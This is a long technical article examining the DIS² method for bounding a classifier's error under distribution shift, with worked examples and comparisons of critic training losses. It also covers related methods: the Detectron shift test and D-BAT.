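Rosenfeld and Garg consider this the closest earlier work to theirs. They object that it yields only an estimate, that it has many settings to tune, and that training whole networks as check models does not scale to modern architectures. They also replace the loss it uses to produce disagreement. DIS² has weaker requirements for its critics, which can be very inaccurate on the target and are only linear models on fixed features.

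### Circles and squares

Rosenfeld and Garg illustrate the difference with a drawing in which the source points are circles and squares with known labels, the target points have unknown labels, and the models are linear classifiers. One classifier separates source from target, so the H-divergence is 1. Two others agree on all source points and disagree on all target points, so the HΔH-divergence is also 1. Neither divergence depends on which classifier we deploy, so bounds based on either are vacuous for every classifier. The critic bound does depend on the deployed classifier, and is about 50% for one classifier in the drawing and 100% for another.

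Four equal clusters at the corners of a square are enough to reproduce this. The lower two are the source, with circles on the left and squares on the right, and the upper two are the target. The example leaves out sampling error.

Suppose first that ĥ is a vertical cut down the middle, so it labels the upper-left cluster circles and the upper-right cluster squares. A critic that agreed with ĥ on both lower clusters and disagreed on both upper ones would have to put diagonally opposite corners in the same class, which no straight cut can do. A critic that agrees with ĥ on the source can therefore disagree on at most one upper cluster, giving a discrepancy of 0.5 and a bound of 50%.

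Now suppose that ĥ is a slanted cut that separates the source correctly but classifies both upper clusters as squares. Another slanted cut also separates the source correctly but classifies both as circles. It disagrees with ĥ on every target point, so the bound is 100%. This is reasonable because the second cut is just as simple as ĥ and fits all the labels we have.

The same four clusters show what happens to λ. For the vertical classifier, there are four ways to label the two target clusters:

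| True labels, upper left and upper right | λ | True error | HΔH bound | Fixed-classifier bound with λ | DIS² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, squares | 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Squares, squares | 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Circles, circles | 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Squares, circles | 50 points | 100% | 150% | 100% | 50% |

Fixing the classifier accounts for the whole improvement from 100% to 50% in the first three rows, and Zhang and colleagues had already taken that step. DIS² differs from their zero-one bound only in the last row. There the true labels put opposite corners in the same class, every straight cut gets at least one cluster wrong, and λ supplies exactly the 50 points that the critic misses. DIS² has no λ, so its bound is too low. (In general, the best critic can fall short by at most λ.)

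But with only source labels and unlabeled target points, one cannot tell which row applies, and so cannot fill in the λ column. Rosenfeld and Garg get a numerical bound by assuming that the last row does not occur. Their assumption is about the critic that training returns, so an imperfect search does not necessarily invalidate the bound. A worst-pair bound, by contrast, loses its guarantee if training misses the worst pair.

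## What does the restricted critic class assumption say?

The assumption is that the true labeling's disagreement discrepancy with ĥ is no larger than the critic's. Rosenfeld and Garg state it for two critics, and their theorem uses the stronger version.

### The best critic and the critic that training finds

The *best-critic version* (Assumption 3.3 in their paper) compares the true labeling with whichever critic in the class H has the largest discrepancy:

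Δ(ĥ, y*) ≤ max over h′ in H of Δ(ĥ, h′)

The *found-critic version* (Assumption 3.5) compares it with the critic h′ that training actually returns:

Δ(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ(ĥ, h′)

The found critic belongs to H, so its discrepancy cannot exceed the best critic's. The found-critic version therefore implies the best-critic version, but not the other way round. Suppose the tumour classifier's error rises from 8% to 33% at the new hospital, a discrepancy of 25 points. If the best linear critic has a discrepancy of 30 points but training returns one with 22, the found-critic version is false even though the best-critic version is true. Ignoring sampling, the bound is then 8% plus 22 points, or 30%, which is three points below the actual error.

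Training can miss the best critic because it sees only finite samples, and because it maximizes a smooth stand-in for the discrepancy (a *surrogate*) instead of the discrepancy itself. Rosenfeld and Garg give a rough formula for the cost of each. If the best-critic version is true, then with high probability

Δ(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ(ĥ, h′) + O( √( log(1/δ) / min(n_S, n_T) ) ) + γ

The O stands for a constant factor that they do not work out. For δ = 0.01, the square root is 3 percentage points if the smaller sample has 5,000 images and 26 points if it has 68. The last term, γ, depends on how tightly the surrogate follows the zero-one count, and more data does not remove it. The theorem omits both terms, so it has to assume that the found critic is good enough without them. Rosenfeld and Garg consider this reasonable because their bound held up in tests without the terms.

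The found-critic version can therefore be true for one training run and false for another, even with the same classifier and the same shift. Marchant and colleagues trained three linear critics on the logits of a CIFAR-10 classifier, each with a different loss, using pixelated photographs as the target. The critics' discrepancies were 17.1, 36.9 and 65.9 points. The true error was 32.0%, so the true labeling's discrepancy was at most 32 points, which two of the critics exceeded. The critic with the 17.1-point discrepancy, trained with a loss from earlier work by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, gave a bound of 28.1%, below the true error.

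### Why the class has to be restricted

If any function at all may serve as a critic, the true labeling is one of the candidates and the best-critic version is automatically true. The bound that results is easy to work out. Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the probabilities of input x in the source and the target. A critic that disagrees with ĥ on x adds p_T(x) to its target disagreement and p_S(x) to its source disagreement, so it gains p_T(x) − p_S(x) in discrepancy. The best unrestricted critic therefore disagrees with ĥ exactly on the inputs that are more common in the target, as an appendix by Marchant and colleagues shows. Its discrepancy is

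sum of p_T(x) − p_S(x) over all x with p_T(x) > p_S(x)

which is the total variation distance between source and target inputs.

Suppose that critics, like the classifier ĥ that labels dark patches as tumours and pale ones as healthy, can use only whether a patch is dark or pale. Pale patches make up 40% of the source and 64% of the target. The critic with the largest discrepancy agrees with ĥ on dark patches and disagrees on pale ones, so its discrepancy is 64% − 40%, or 24 points. Adding the source error of 20% gives a bound of 44% on the target error. The true target error was 17% or 28%, depending on what caused the change.

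The 24 points would be the same for any other classifier, because the total variation distance does not depend on ĥ. An unrestricted critic measures only how much the inputs have changed, not how the change affects the classifier. For whole images the distance is usually close to 1, which makes the bound vacuous. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore say that the assumption is only meaningful for a restricted class, which may not contain the true labeling.

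Removing critics from the class can lower the largest discrepancy but not raise it, so the bound from the best critic either tightens or stays the same. If we remove too many, every remaining critic has a smaller discrepancy with ĥ than the true labels do. For example, a class containing only ĥ has a largest discrepancy of zero, so the bound amounts to a claim that the error does not rise. A class containing only y* would give the exact target error, but we would need the labels to construct it.

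Because the logits are linear functions of the features, every linear critic on the logits is also a linear critic on the features. The best logit critic therefore never gives a higher bound than the best feature critic, and its bound is more likely to be too low.

### How far can the best critic fall short?

The best-critic version fails by at most λ, the ideal joint error from the older bounds. With h* again the model in H that attains λ, two inequalities from the proof of the HΔH bound are enough to show this:

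ε_T(ĥ, y*) ≤ ε_T(ĥ, h*) + ε_T(h*, y*)

ε_S(ĥ, h*) ≤ ε_S(ĥ, y*) + ε_S(h*, y*)

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives

Δ(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ(ĥ, h*) + λ

Since h* is in H, the best critic's discrepancy is at least Δ(ĥ, h*). If some linear critic misclassifies 2% of source patches and 5% of target patches, the best critic's discrepancy is at most 7 percentage points below that of the true labels. For the critic that training finds, this limit increases by the gap between its discrepancy and the best critic's.

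The shortfall can be as large as λ, as a small example shows. Each input is a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the source and between 1 and 3 in the target. The classifier ĥ predicts 1 above 0.5 and 0 below. The true label is 1 between 0.5 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. So ĥ makes no mistakes on the source and gets every target input wrong, which gives the true labeling a discrepancy of 100 percentage points.

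The critics are single thresholds, which may predict 1 either above the cut or below it. To disagree with ĥ on the whole target, a critic has to predict 0 there:

- A critic that predicts 1 above its cut must move the cut up to 3. It then predicts 0 on the whole source as well and disagrees with ĥ on the upper half.
- A critic that predicts 1 below its cut can place the cut at 1. It then predicts 1 on the whole source and disagrees with ĥ on the lower half.

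Either way the discrepancy is 100 − 50 = 50 points, and no other threshold gives a larger one. The bound is 50%, but the true error is 100%. The smallest sum of source and target errors that any threshold achieves, λ, is 0.5. A model that always predicts 0 achieves it, since it is right on the whole target and wrong on half the source. The best critic's discrepancy falls short of the true error by the same amount, 50 points.

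Something similar could happen with the tumour classifier, where the input is the network's tumour score. A darker stain at the new hospital could push every score above any seen at the old hospitals, so that ĥ calls every patch a tumour although all are healthy. A critic would need two thresholds to express this, labelling a patch a tumour only when its score is between 0.5 and 1. If the network's two logits always sum to zero, one determines the other, so a linear critic on them is a single threshold on the score.

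The same classifier's target error depends on the true labels. It is 0% if every input above 0.5 has the label 1, but 100% if only the inputs between 0.5 and 1 do.

| Critics allowed | Best critic's discrepancy | Bound | Correct if error is 0%? | Correct if error is 100%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ĥ itself | 0 points | 0% | yes | no |
| One threshold | 50 points | 50% | yes | no |
| Up to two thresholds | 100 points | 100% | yes | yes |
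| Every function | 100 points | 100% | yes | yes |

The source labels and the target inputs are the same under both truths, so they cannot tell us which row to use.

The assumption can hold even when λ is large. Suppose the target labels alternate between 0 and 1 in very thin bands, with the source labels as before. Every threshold gets about half the target wrong, so λ is again about 0.5. But ĥ also gets only half the target wrong, so the 50% bound is correct. The assumption requires some critic to be at least as bad for ĥ as the true labels are, which is easier to satisfy than requiring a critic to match the labels.

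The inequality also clarifies Mishra and Liu's bound, which adds a term λ. Their y* is the best joint model *within* the class, so the best-critic version is automatically true, and λ covers the difference between y* and the real labels. They say that λ is zero when source and target share a labeling. This is right if the shared labeling belongs to the class, but in the threshold example it lies outside the class and λ is 0.5. Dropping λ for such labelings means relying on the assumption again.

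### One classifier at a time

The assumption is about one particular ĥ. In the threshold example, replace ĥ with a classifier that always predicts 0, and keep the labels and critics as they were. Its error falls from 50% on the source to 0% on the target, so the true labeling's discrepancy is −50 points and the assumption is true. (The bound is useless, though. A critic that predicts 1 above 1 has a discrepancy of 100 points, which puts the bound at 150%.)

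The best-critic version can fail only if the error rises from source to target. Otherwise, Δ(ĥ, y*) is at most zero, and the best critic's discrepancy is never negative.

Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the assumption may well be false for some classifiers. It only needs to be true for those whose error someone wants to bound, such as networks trained by gradient descent to make few errors on the source. These are a tiny fraction of all possible classifiers.

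The critic class also depends on ĥ, because critics take that network's features or logits as input. Retraining the network therefore changes both its mistakes and the available critics, so good results for one kind of network are weak evidence about networks trained in another way. Domain-adversarial training in particular makes large discrepancies harder for critics to achieve.

### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

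The found-critic version of the assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error, so one could object that the theorem assumes its conclusion. A cruder rule, "the target error is at most the source error plus 20 points", can also be validly proved by assuming that the error rises by at most 20 points, but nobody would accept it as a guarantee.

To some extent the objection applies to every bound of this kind. Unlabeled data can't bound the error without an assumption, and any assumption strong enough to justify the DIS² bound also implies the found-critic inequality. In that sense Rosenfeld and Garg assume as little as they can. But because the assumption is no stronger than the bound, the theorem doesn't make the bound easier to believe, and the reasons for believing it have to come from elsewhere.

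Rosenfeld and Garg reply that every label-free method depends on some condition, and that it helps to know what the condition is. Anyone who uses a confidence-based method on a new shift implicitly assumes that an unknown condition still holds. The restricted critic class assumption is explicit, so people can at least argue about whether it holds.

Their argument for the assumption has two parts. First, the critic is chosen to make ĥ look bad, but the true labeling is not. Second, suppose every reasonably simple labeling that roughly fits the source labels implies that ĥ does well on the target. They propose that ĥ is then more likely to do well than the true labeling is to be very complex. They support this with evidence from other work that linear functions of a network's features can remain accurate under shift.

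They also used the assumption to predict a likely failure. Domain-adversarial training indirectly lowers the largest discrepancy any critic can reach, so they expected the bound to be less reliable for networks trained that way, and it was. The 20-point rule gives no comparable way to predict where it will fail.

The reply succeeds in this respect because the assumption has content that people can reason about, but it leaves two gaps. First, under the principle, low error is only "more likely", while the theorem requires the inequality to be true, so users have to judge how likely that is. Second, "simple" here means linear in the features or logits of one particular network. The true labeling in the threshold example is easy to describe, since it needs only two cuts instead of one, yet it lies outside the class and makes the bound wrong by 50 points. Knowing that this failure is possible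 would not help a user notice it, because the bound is 50% whether the true error is 0% or 100%.

### Three routes to failure

Marchant and colleagues say that the assumption depends on how expressive the critic class is and on two aspects of training, how good the surrogate is and how well the optimization works. They also assume at the outset that labels given the input stay the same, which excludes a change in the labels as another way for the assumption to fail.

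**The class is too poor.** Rosenfeld and Garg produced this failure deliberately. They found the directions in which a network's features vary most, kept only the top share of them, and trained critics on what remained. As they reduced the share from all of them to 1 in 128, the bounds fell until they were too low on a large fraction of shifts. Training critics on the logits also shrinks the class, but those bounds almost always stayed valid for networks without domain-adversarial training. Validity depends on whether the remaining critics can express mistakes as bad as the real ones, and the size of the class is only a rough guide to that.

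Even if the critic can compute any function of the features, the bound may fail, because the features may omit something that the labels depend on. In the dark-and-pale example, no critic that uses only darkness can have a discrepancy above 24 points. Suppose three quarters of the pale patches at the new hospital are tumours, compared with one in eight at the old hospitals, because tumours at the new hospital absorb the stain poorly. If dark patches are tumours as often as before, the target error is 57%, above the bound of 44%. A critic that used the whole image might distinguish the new hospital's pale patches from those at the old hospitals, and so reach a larger discrepancy.

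Training may fail to find a critic with a large enough discrepancy even if the restricted critic class contains one. More data and longer training do not always solve this. Marchant and colleagues proved that with more than two label classes, perfectly optimizing the surrogate of Rosenfeld and Garg can still miss the largest discrepancy, even with infinite data and no restriction on the critics. The user sees only a low discrepancy, which could also mean that the shift is harmless. Any critic's discrepancy on the true distributions is a lower limit on the best critic's, so finding a better critic can show that an earlier bound was too optimistic, but failing to find one does not show that none exists.

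**The labels have changed.** Suppose the original hospitals adopt a broader definition of a tumour patch, while their patients, stains and scanners stay the same. Source and target now contain the same distribution of images. Every critic disagrees with ĥ equally often on both, so every critic's discrepancy is zero:

Δ(ĥ, h′) = ε_T(ĥ, h′) − ε_S(ĥ, h′) = 0 for every h′

Because there are now two labelings, Δ(ĥ, y*) must mean the rise in error from the old labels to the new ones. Any rise is more than zero and breaks the assumption. A richer critic class would not help, because the total variation distance is also zero. Better training would not help either.

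For example, suppose the classifier's error is 8% under the old definition, and the new definition changes 10% of all patches from healthy to tumour. If ĥ calls all of these patches healthy, its error rises to 18%. With 5,000 images from each distribution and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 12.8%, which is the sum of 8 points for source error, 0 for the discrepancy and 4.8 for sampling.

If we know roughly how many labels changed, we can correct for it. Write y_S for the old labeling and y_T for the new one. The triangle inequality gives

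ε_T(ĥ, y_T) ≤ ε_T(ĥ, y_S) + ε_T(y_S, y_T)

The last term is the share of target images whose label changed. If the assumption is true for the old labeling, adding this share to the bound makes it valid for the new labeling. In the example this gives 22.8%, above the true error of 18%. We can't determine the share from the images alone, but a hospital could estimate it by comparing the old and new annotation guidelines, or by having a pathologist relabel a few hundred of the old slides.

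## How is the critic trained, and does the choice of loss matter?

The critic is a single linear layer on top of the deployed network, so training it takes far less computing than training the network did. Rosenfeld and Garg and Marchant and colleagues follow the same basic procedure:

1. Keep every weight of ĥ fixed. Compute the features or logits of each source and target image, and record the class that ĥ predicts.
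2. Set aside part of each sample for evaluation.
3. On the rest, train a new linear layer to give the same answer as ĥ on source images and any other answer on target images.
4. Repeat this from different random starting weights.
5. Measure each critic's discrepancy on the held-out images and keep the critic with the largest.

True labels play no part in these steps. They enter the bound only through the source error of ĥ.

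For a ten-class network with 512 features, a critic on the features has 5,130 trainable parameters and a critic on the logits has 110. In one set of experiments, Marchant and colleagues trained 30 logit critics in parallel, each for 100 passes over the data, using AdamW, a standard gradient method. Rosenfeld and Garg vary both the training settings and the starting weights.

Keeping the largest discrepancy is the conservative choice because it gives the highest of the 30 bounds. It can replace a bound that was too low with a valid one, but it never makes a valid bound invalid. Keeping the critic with the lowest training loss would not guarantee the highest bound, since the loss is only a proxy for the discrepancy.

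Training needs a smooth stand-in for the discrepancy because the discrepancy counts predictions, and a tiny change in the critic's weights usually changes none of them, which leaves gradient descent with no direction to follow. So training minimizes the sum of two smooth averages, an agreement loss on the source and a disagreement loss on the target. The agreement loss is −log q, where q is the probability that the critic gives to the class ĥ predicts. This is the usual cross-entropy, which is zero when the critic is certain of that class and grows without limit as q falls to zero. Everyone uses this loss for the source, but there are several proposals for the target loss.

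### Losses that reward disagreement

Let s₀ be the critic's logit for the class ĥ predicts, m the average of its other logits, and K the number of classes. The last two columns give the value of each loss on two example target images. There are three classes, and ĥ predicts the first class for both images. On the first image, the critic's logits are (2, 3, −10), so it predicts the second class and disagrees with ĥ. On the second, they are (1, 0.9, 0.9), so it narrowly agrees. Training minimizes the loss to make the critic disagree with ĥ on target images, so the loss should be lower on the first image.

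| Disagreement loss | Formula | (2, 3, −10), disagrees | (1, 0.9, 0.9), agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative cross-entropy | log q | −1.31 | −1.03 |
| Detectron | average of −log(probability) over the other K − 1 classes | 6.81 | 1.13 |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(s₀ − m)) / log 2 | 7.94 | 1.07 |
| Complement | −log(1 − q) | 0.31 | 0.44 |

**Negative cross-entropy** is the loss that Chuang and colleagues used for their check models. It gets this pair right, but it can fall without limit on a single image, so a lower total loss can mean fewer disagreements. Suppose there are two target images and two classes. A critic with q = 0.4 on both images disagrees with ĥ on both, and its total loss is −1.8. A critic with q = 0.99 on one image and 0.001 on the other disagrees only once, but its total is −6.9, so minimizing the loss favors the second critic. The gradient with respect to s₀ is 1 − q, which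 is largest on images where the critic already disagrees with ĥ and almost zero on images where it firmly agrees, which are the ones training needs to change.

**The Detectron loss** comes from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022), which introduced a test called the Detectron. It is the cross-entropy between the critic's probabilities and a uniform distribution over all classes except the one ĥ predicts, so the critic minimizes it by spreading its probability evenly over those classes. In the example, the loss is high because the critic gives the third class almost no probability, even though it already clearly disagrees with ĥ by predicting the second class.

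Rosenfeld and Garg designed the **logistic loss** for DIS² to have two properties that they found missing in earlier disagreement losses. First, it is convex in the logits, meaning that the loss at the midpoint between two sets of logits is never above the average of the losses at the two ends. For a linear critic, gradient descent then can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Second, the loss is at least 1 whenever the critic agrees with ĥ, so a low average loss guarantees a low share of agreements. This bound holds because s₀ is the largest logit when they agree, so it is at least as large as the average of the others, and the loss is at least log 2 / log 2 = 1.

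The average m is also the loss's weakness. The critic disagrees as soon as *one* other logit exceeds s₀, but the loss drops below 1 only when the *average* of the other logits exceeds s₀. In the example, that average is (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5, so s₀ − m is 5.5 and the loss is 7.94 (5.5 without the factor 1/log 2). Raising the third logit from −10 to −5 would reduce the loss as much as raising the second from 3 to 8, even though the third would still be below s₀.

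**The complement loss**, −log(1 − q), depends only on q, the probability the critic gives to the class ĥ predicts. In the example q is 0.27, so the loss is 0.31. Marchant and colleagues proposed it in December 2025 as the mirror image of the agreement loss, −log q. Its gradient with respect to s₀ is q, so the gradient is largest on images where the critic still strongly agrees with ĥ.

With two classes, the Detectron, logistic and complement losses are the same function, apart from a constant factor of 1/log 2. Camelyon17 has two classes, so the choice among them makes little difference for the tumour classifier. The choice matters for problems with three or more classes.

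### The complement loss had been tried before

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced a training method called D-BAT, in which a second network learns to disagree with a first one on unlabeled data. If the first network gives probability p to its own predicted class, and the second gives that class probability q, their disagreement loss is

−log( p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q )

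This loss is the negative log of the probability that exactly one of two independent draws, one from each network's probabilities, is the predicted class. If the first network gives that class probability p = 1 and the second gives it probability q, the loss reduces to −log(1 − q). If the first network is less sure, the loss is bounded. With p = 0.9, it can't exceed about 2.3, however strongly the second network agrees.

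When Rosenfeld and Garg compared their loss with this one in 2023, they used only the first network's predicted class and wrote the D-BAT loss as

log( 1 + exp(s₀) / (sum of exp(s) over the other classes) )

The expression inside the logarithm is the sum over all classes divided by the sum over the other classes, which is 1/(1 − q), so the formula equals −log(1 − q). This is the D-BAT loss that Rosenfeld and Garg had already tested, although Marchant and colleagues present it as new.

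Rosenfeld and Garg objected that it has neither of the two properties they wanted. Both objections are correct for three or more classes:

- It isn't convex. At logits (0, 2, −2) and (0, −2, 2) the loss is 0.12, but at the midpoint (0, 0, 0) it is 0.41. The critic can disagree by choosing the second class or the third, and a compromise between them is worse than either.
- It can be small when the critic agrees. With ten classes, a critic that gives 11% to the class ĥ predicts and 9.9% to each of the others agrees with ĥ, but its loss is only 0.12.

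The first objection also affects how much the random starts matter. With the logistic loss and a linear critic, training heads towards the same lowest loss from every start, and the critics differ mainly because training is noisy and stops after a fixed number of passes. With the complement loss, different starts can end in different local minima, so there is more to gain from trying 30 starts.

Marchant and colleagues judge the losses by another standard. They ask whether minimizing a loss perfectly would lead to the largest discrepancy.

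### Bayes consistency and the density ratio

A surrogate is *Bayes consistent* if the true discrepancy approaches its maximum whenever the surrogate approaches its minimum. The definition assumes unlimited data and allows any function as a critic, so more data or a more flexible critic can't fix an inconsistent surrogate.

An unrestricted critic maximizes the disagreement discrepancy by disagreeing with ĥ exactly on the inputs that are more common in the target than in the source. These are the inputs whose *density ratio* p_S/p_T is below 1, where p_S and p_T are an input's probabilities (or densities) in the source and the target. A consistent surrogate loss should lead to the same rule.

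For the logistic loss, the critic's best choice gives the same logit to all the classes that ĥ does not predict. Suppose s₀ is level with them, so that the critic is on the verge of changing its prediction. The agreement loss then pushes s₀ up with a force of p_S(K − 1)/K, and the disagreement loss pushes it down with a force of p_T/2. (This follows Marchant and colleagues in leaving out the factor 1/log 2.) The two balance when

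p_S/p_T = K / (2K − 2)

With the Detectron loss, the critic disagrees only below a ratio of 1/(K − 1). The loss makes the critic spread its remaining probability over all the other classes, so above that ratio none of them gets enough to become its prediction.

| Number of classes | Best critic disagrees below | Logistic loss | Detectron loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
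| 10 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The surrogate's inconsistency follows from these thresholds. If an input's ratio is between the threshold and 1, the critic that minimizes the surrogate wrongly agrees with ĥ on that input, which lowers the discrepancy by p_T − p_S.

Suppose a ten-class photo classifier meets three kinds of image, and the critic can treat each kind differently:

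| Kind of image | Source | Target | Ratio | Best critic | Logistic loss | Detectron loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 10% | 5 | agrees | agrees | agrees |
| Hazy | 42% | 50% | 0.84 | disagrees | agrees | agrees |
| Frosted | 8% | 40% | 0.20 | disagrees | disagrees | agrees |
| **Discrepancy** | | | | **40 points** | **32 points** | **0 points** |

If the true errors were worth 36 points, the best critic would give a valid bound but the logistic critic would not, even with unlimited data. The Detectron critic would be no different from a copy of ĥ.

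The thresholds also depend on the weight of each term. With the factor 1/log 2 in Rosenfeld and Garg's definition, the logistic threshold for ten classes rises from 0.56 to 0.80, which is closer to 1 but still too low. For two classes it rises to 1.44, which is too high. They originally also divided the agreement loss by log K. For ten classes, this would raise the threshold to 1.85, and the critic would disagree even on inputs that are much more common in the source than in the target. They dropped that division because it seemed unnecessary, and found that the discrepancy often went up, which is consistent with the thresholds.

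### Is the complement loss consistent?

For the complement loss, the best q at an input minimizes −p_S log q − p_T log(1 − q), which gives

q = p_S / (p_S + p_T)

This is below one half exactly when the density ratio is below 1. Marchant and colleagues conclude that the critic disagrees with ĥ in that case, and that their surrogate is Bayes consistent for any number of classes.

The consistency theorem holds for two classes but is false as stated for three or more, because q, the critic's probability for the class ĥ predicts, can then be below one half and still be the largest. Suppose there are three classes and one kind of image makes up 40% of the source and 60% of the target. The source-to-target ratio is 2/3, and the complement loss is lowest at q = 0.4. A critic with probabilities (0.4, 0.6, 0) disagrees with ĥ on these images and gains 20 points of discrepancy, while a critic with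 probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) agrees with ĥ and gains nothing. Both critics have the same loss, and no critic has a lower one, so minimizing the loss does not guarantee the largest discrepancy.

The complement loss still has an advantage in theory, because some of the critics that minimize it reach the largest discrepancy, while the only critic that minimizes the logistic or Detectron surrogate can fail to. In the worst case, where the critic spreads its remaining probability evenly, the complement loss has the same threshold as the Detectron loss. This case is probably uncommon in practice, because a trained network usually has only one or two serious alternatives for an image.

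It is also unclear how much Bayes consistency matters for DIS². If no image can come from both distributions, the density ratio is 0 for every target image, and all three surrogates lead an unrestricted critic to the right answer. But an unrestricted critic would make the bound vacuous. A linear critic on the logits has to give similar answers for source and target images with similar logits, so the balance of source and target among those images acts roughly like the density ratio.

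A guarantee for the actual class of critics, called *H-consistency*, would be more relevant. Marchant and colleagues do not pursue it because existing results cover simple classes, such as linear models, and not deep networks. The critics in DIS² are linear, however, so extending those results to the disagreement discrepancy might be more useful here than a theorem about unrestricted critics. Without such a result, the case for one loss over another rests mainly on experiments.

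### Two experiments with opposite rankings

Rosenfeld and Garg trained critics with negative cross-entropy, their version of the D-BAT loss, and the logistic loss, using the same settings and random seeds for all three. Negative cross-entropy gave by far the smallest discrepancies. The logistic loss gave slightly larger discrepancies on average than the D-BAT loss, both on training data (p = 0.024) and on held-out data (p = 0.009). The D-BAT loss reached very high discrepancies on some shifts, and they suggested that it might suit a particular type of shift.

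In 2025, Marchant and colleagues reran Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments with their code, comparing the logistic and complement losses on 130 combinations of shift and model, which covered 11 image datasets and five ways of training the deployed network. The complement loss, whose formula had come second in 2023, reached the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the combinations (paired test, p = 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹).

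Part of the disagreement may come from differences between shifts. Marchant and colleagues list results for individual shifts, with one run per shift, for networks trained in the ordinary way. The complement loss had its largest leads on small photographs with added corruption, with 45.7 points against 15.5 on CIFAR-10 with frost and 91.3 against 56.0 on CIFAR-100 with spatter. It did worse on two shifts where the target contains new subtypes of the same classes, with 31.2 against 39.0 on Living17 and 18.7 against 23.0 on the similar dataset Entity13. This fits the earlier remark that the formula does very well only on some shifts.

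The mix of shifts can't explain everything, though, since the second experiment used the same datasets as the first. The critics may have differed too. In the 2023 comparison, the logistic critics' discrepancy was less than half as large on held-out data as on training data. A drop that large suggests these critics took the full features as input. Such critics have thousands of parameters and overfit more easily than the logit critics in the 2025 comparison, which have 110. A loss that helps the logit critics may therefore not help the larger ones.

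Users can train critics with both losses and keep the critic with the largest held-out discrepancy. Rosenfeld and Garg suggest splitting the held-out data, using one part to choose the critic and the other to compute the bound. But the bound is valid without the split, for the same reason that choosing among 30 random starts needs no correction.

### A safer critic gives a looser bound

A larger discrepancy makes the assumption easier to satisfy, and in the 130-case comparison the complement loss led to fewer bounds below the true error. It also raises the bound on shifts where the logistic critic was already good enough. These are some of the single-run results of Marchant and colleagues, with bounds capped at 100%:

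| Shift | True error | Detectron loss | Logistic loss | Complement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, colour saturation changed | 8.8% | 12.6% | 15.4% | 37.6% |
| CIFAR-10, frost added | 16.9% | 16.9% | 26.5% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100, spatter added | 30.0% | 46.1% | 84.2% | 100% |
| Satellite images, later years | 47.1% | 55.3% | 74.5% | 95.3% |
| Living17, new subtypes | 69.5% | 61.8% | 84.9% | 77.1% |
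| OfficeHome, product photos to everyday photos | 24.6% | 47.4% | 97.4% | 100% |

Across the 17 shifts in the list, the true error averages 39%, the logistic bound 71% and the complement bound 80%. The complement bound is vacuous on seven shifts, including all three from OfficeHome, and the logistic bound is vacuous on three. Both losses do poorly on OfficeHome, where even the logistic bound is between 97% and 100%.

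The frost result is harder to dismiss as pessimism, because both losses were used to search the same class of linear critics on the same logits. The best critic in that class must do at least as well as the one found with the complement loss, so a bound based on it would be at least 56.7%, apart from sampling error. The 26.5% bound was valid, but it was much closer to the true error only because the search with the logistic loss missed the better critic.

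The argument for trusting the lower figure assumes that every simple labeling that roughly fits the source implies low error. On the frosted images, one simple labeling implies a much higher error, which weakens the argument, and the logistic critic didn't find it. A user who knew only the 26.5% figure might take it as evidence that no such labeling exists.

The 30-point difference comes entirely from the loss, since the classifier and the kind of data are the same. A user who prefers the logistic loss because its bounds are tighter is relying on an imperfect search to fall short by enough to tighten the bound but not enough to invalidate it. This may work well on average, but it needs evidence from past shifts, because the argument about simple labelings does not support it. Mishra and Liu tried to reduce pessimism more deliberately, by giving less weight to disagreement on target images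 that resemble source images.

### The same objective in other methods

The Detectron and D-BAT both came before DIS² and train models to agree on the source and disagree on the target, but for other purposes:

| Method | On the source, the model should match | Trainable part | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIS² | the predictions of ĥ | one linear layer | an upper limit on target error |
| Detectron | the true labels | whole models | an alarm for harmful shifts |
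| D-BAT | the true labels | a whole second network | models that rely on different features |

The Detectron is for users with very few target images, sometimes only ten. Ginsberg and colleagues give each target image a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of target images. With ten images, disagreeing on all of them counts for 10/11, less than matching the label of a single source image. The model should therefore learn to disagree only where it can do so without mislabeling source images. They train up to five such models in turn, each on the target images where the earlier ones agree with the deployed classifier, and record the share of target images on which at least one model disagrees.

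They then repeat the procedure many times with fresh source images in place of the target images. If the share for the target exceeds 95% of these results, the test raises an alarm. Ten images are too few to split, so the models train on the same images that the test scores. Overfitting to those images would invalidate an error bound, but the comparison runs overfit in the same way.

With ten patches from Camelyon17, the test detected the new hospital in 97% of trials, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The best competing method detected it in 42%. The test does not measure the classifier's error, though, so a hospital would learn that something had changed but not whether the classifier was still accurate enough to use.

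Marchant and colleagues used the complement loss in this test on heart disease records with five levels of severity. They measured how often the test gives a shifted sample a higher score than an unshifted one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The complement loss raised this rate from 0.82 to 0.91 with ten records, and from 0.91 to 0.98 with twenty. When the test is used as an alarm, stronger disagreement does not reduce tightness, because the test compares it with the disagreement that the same loss produces on source data.

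D-BAT uses disagreement to find better models. Neural networks tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the labels, even if that feature is useless on other data. In one experiment, Pagliardini and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour and shape predicted the label equally well in training, then coloured the test digits at random. An ordinary network learned colour and classified 12.3% of the test digits correctly. D-BAT trained a second network to fit the training labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabeled test images, which pushed it towards shape. The better network of the pair classified 90.2% correctly.

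On Camelyon17, D-BAT raised accuracy at the new hospital from 80.3% to 93.1% when the unlabeled patches came from that hospital, and to 88.8% when they came from a different one. So a model trained to disagree with another can be much more accurate than that model.

D-BAT can learn to use shape because it trains a whole network. If the deployed network has discarded shape, a DIS² critic can't recover it, whichever loss it uses.

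## How did the bound perform in its original tests?

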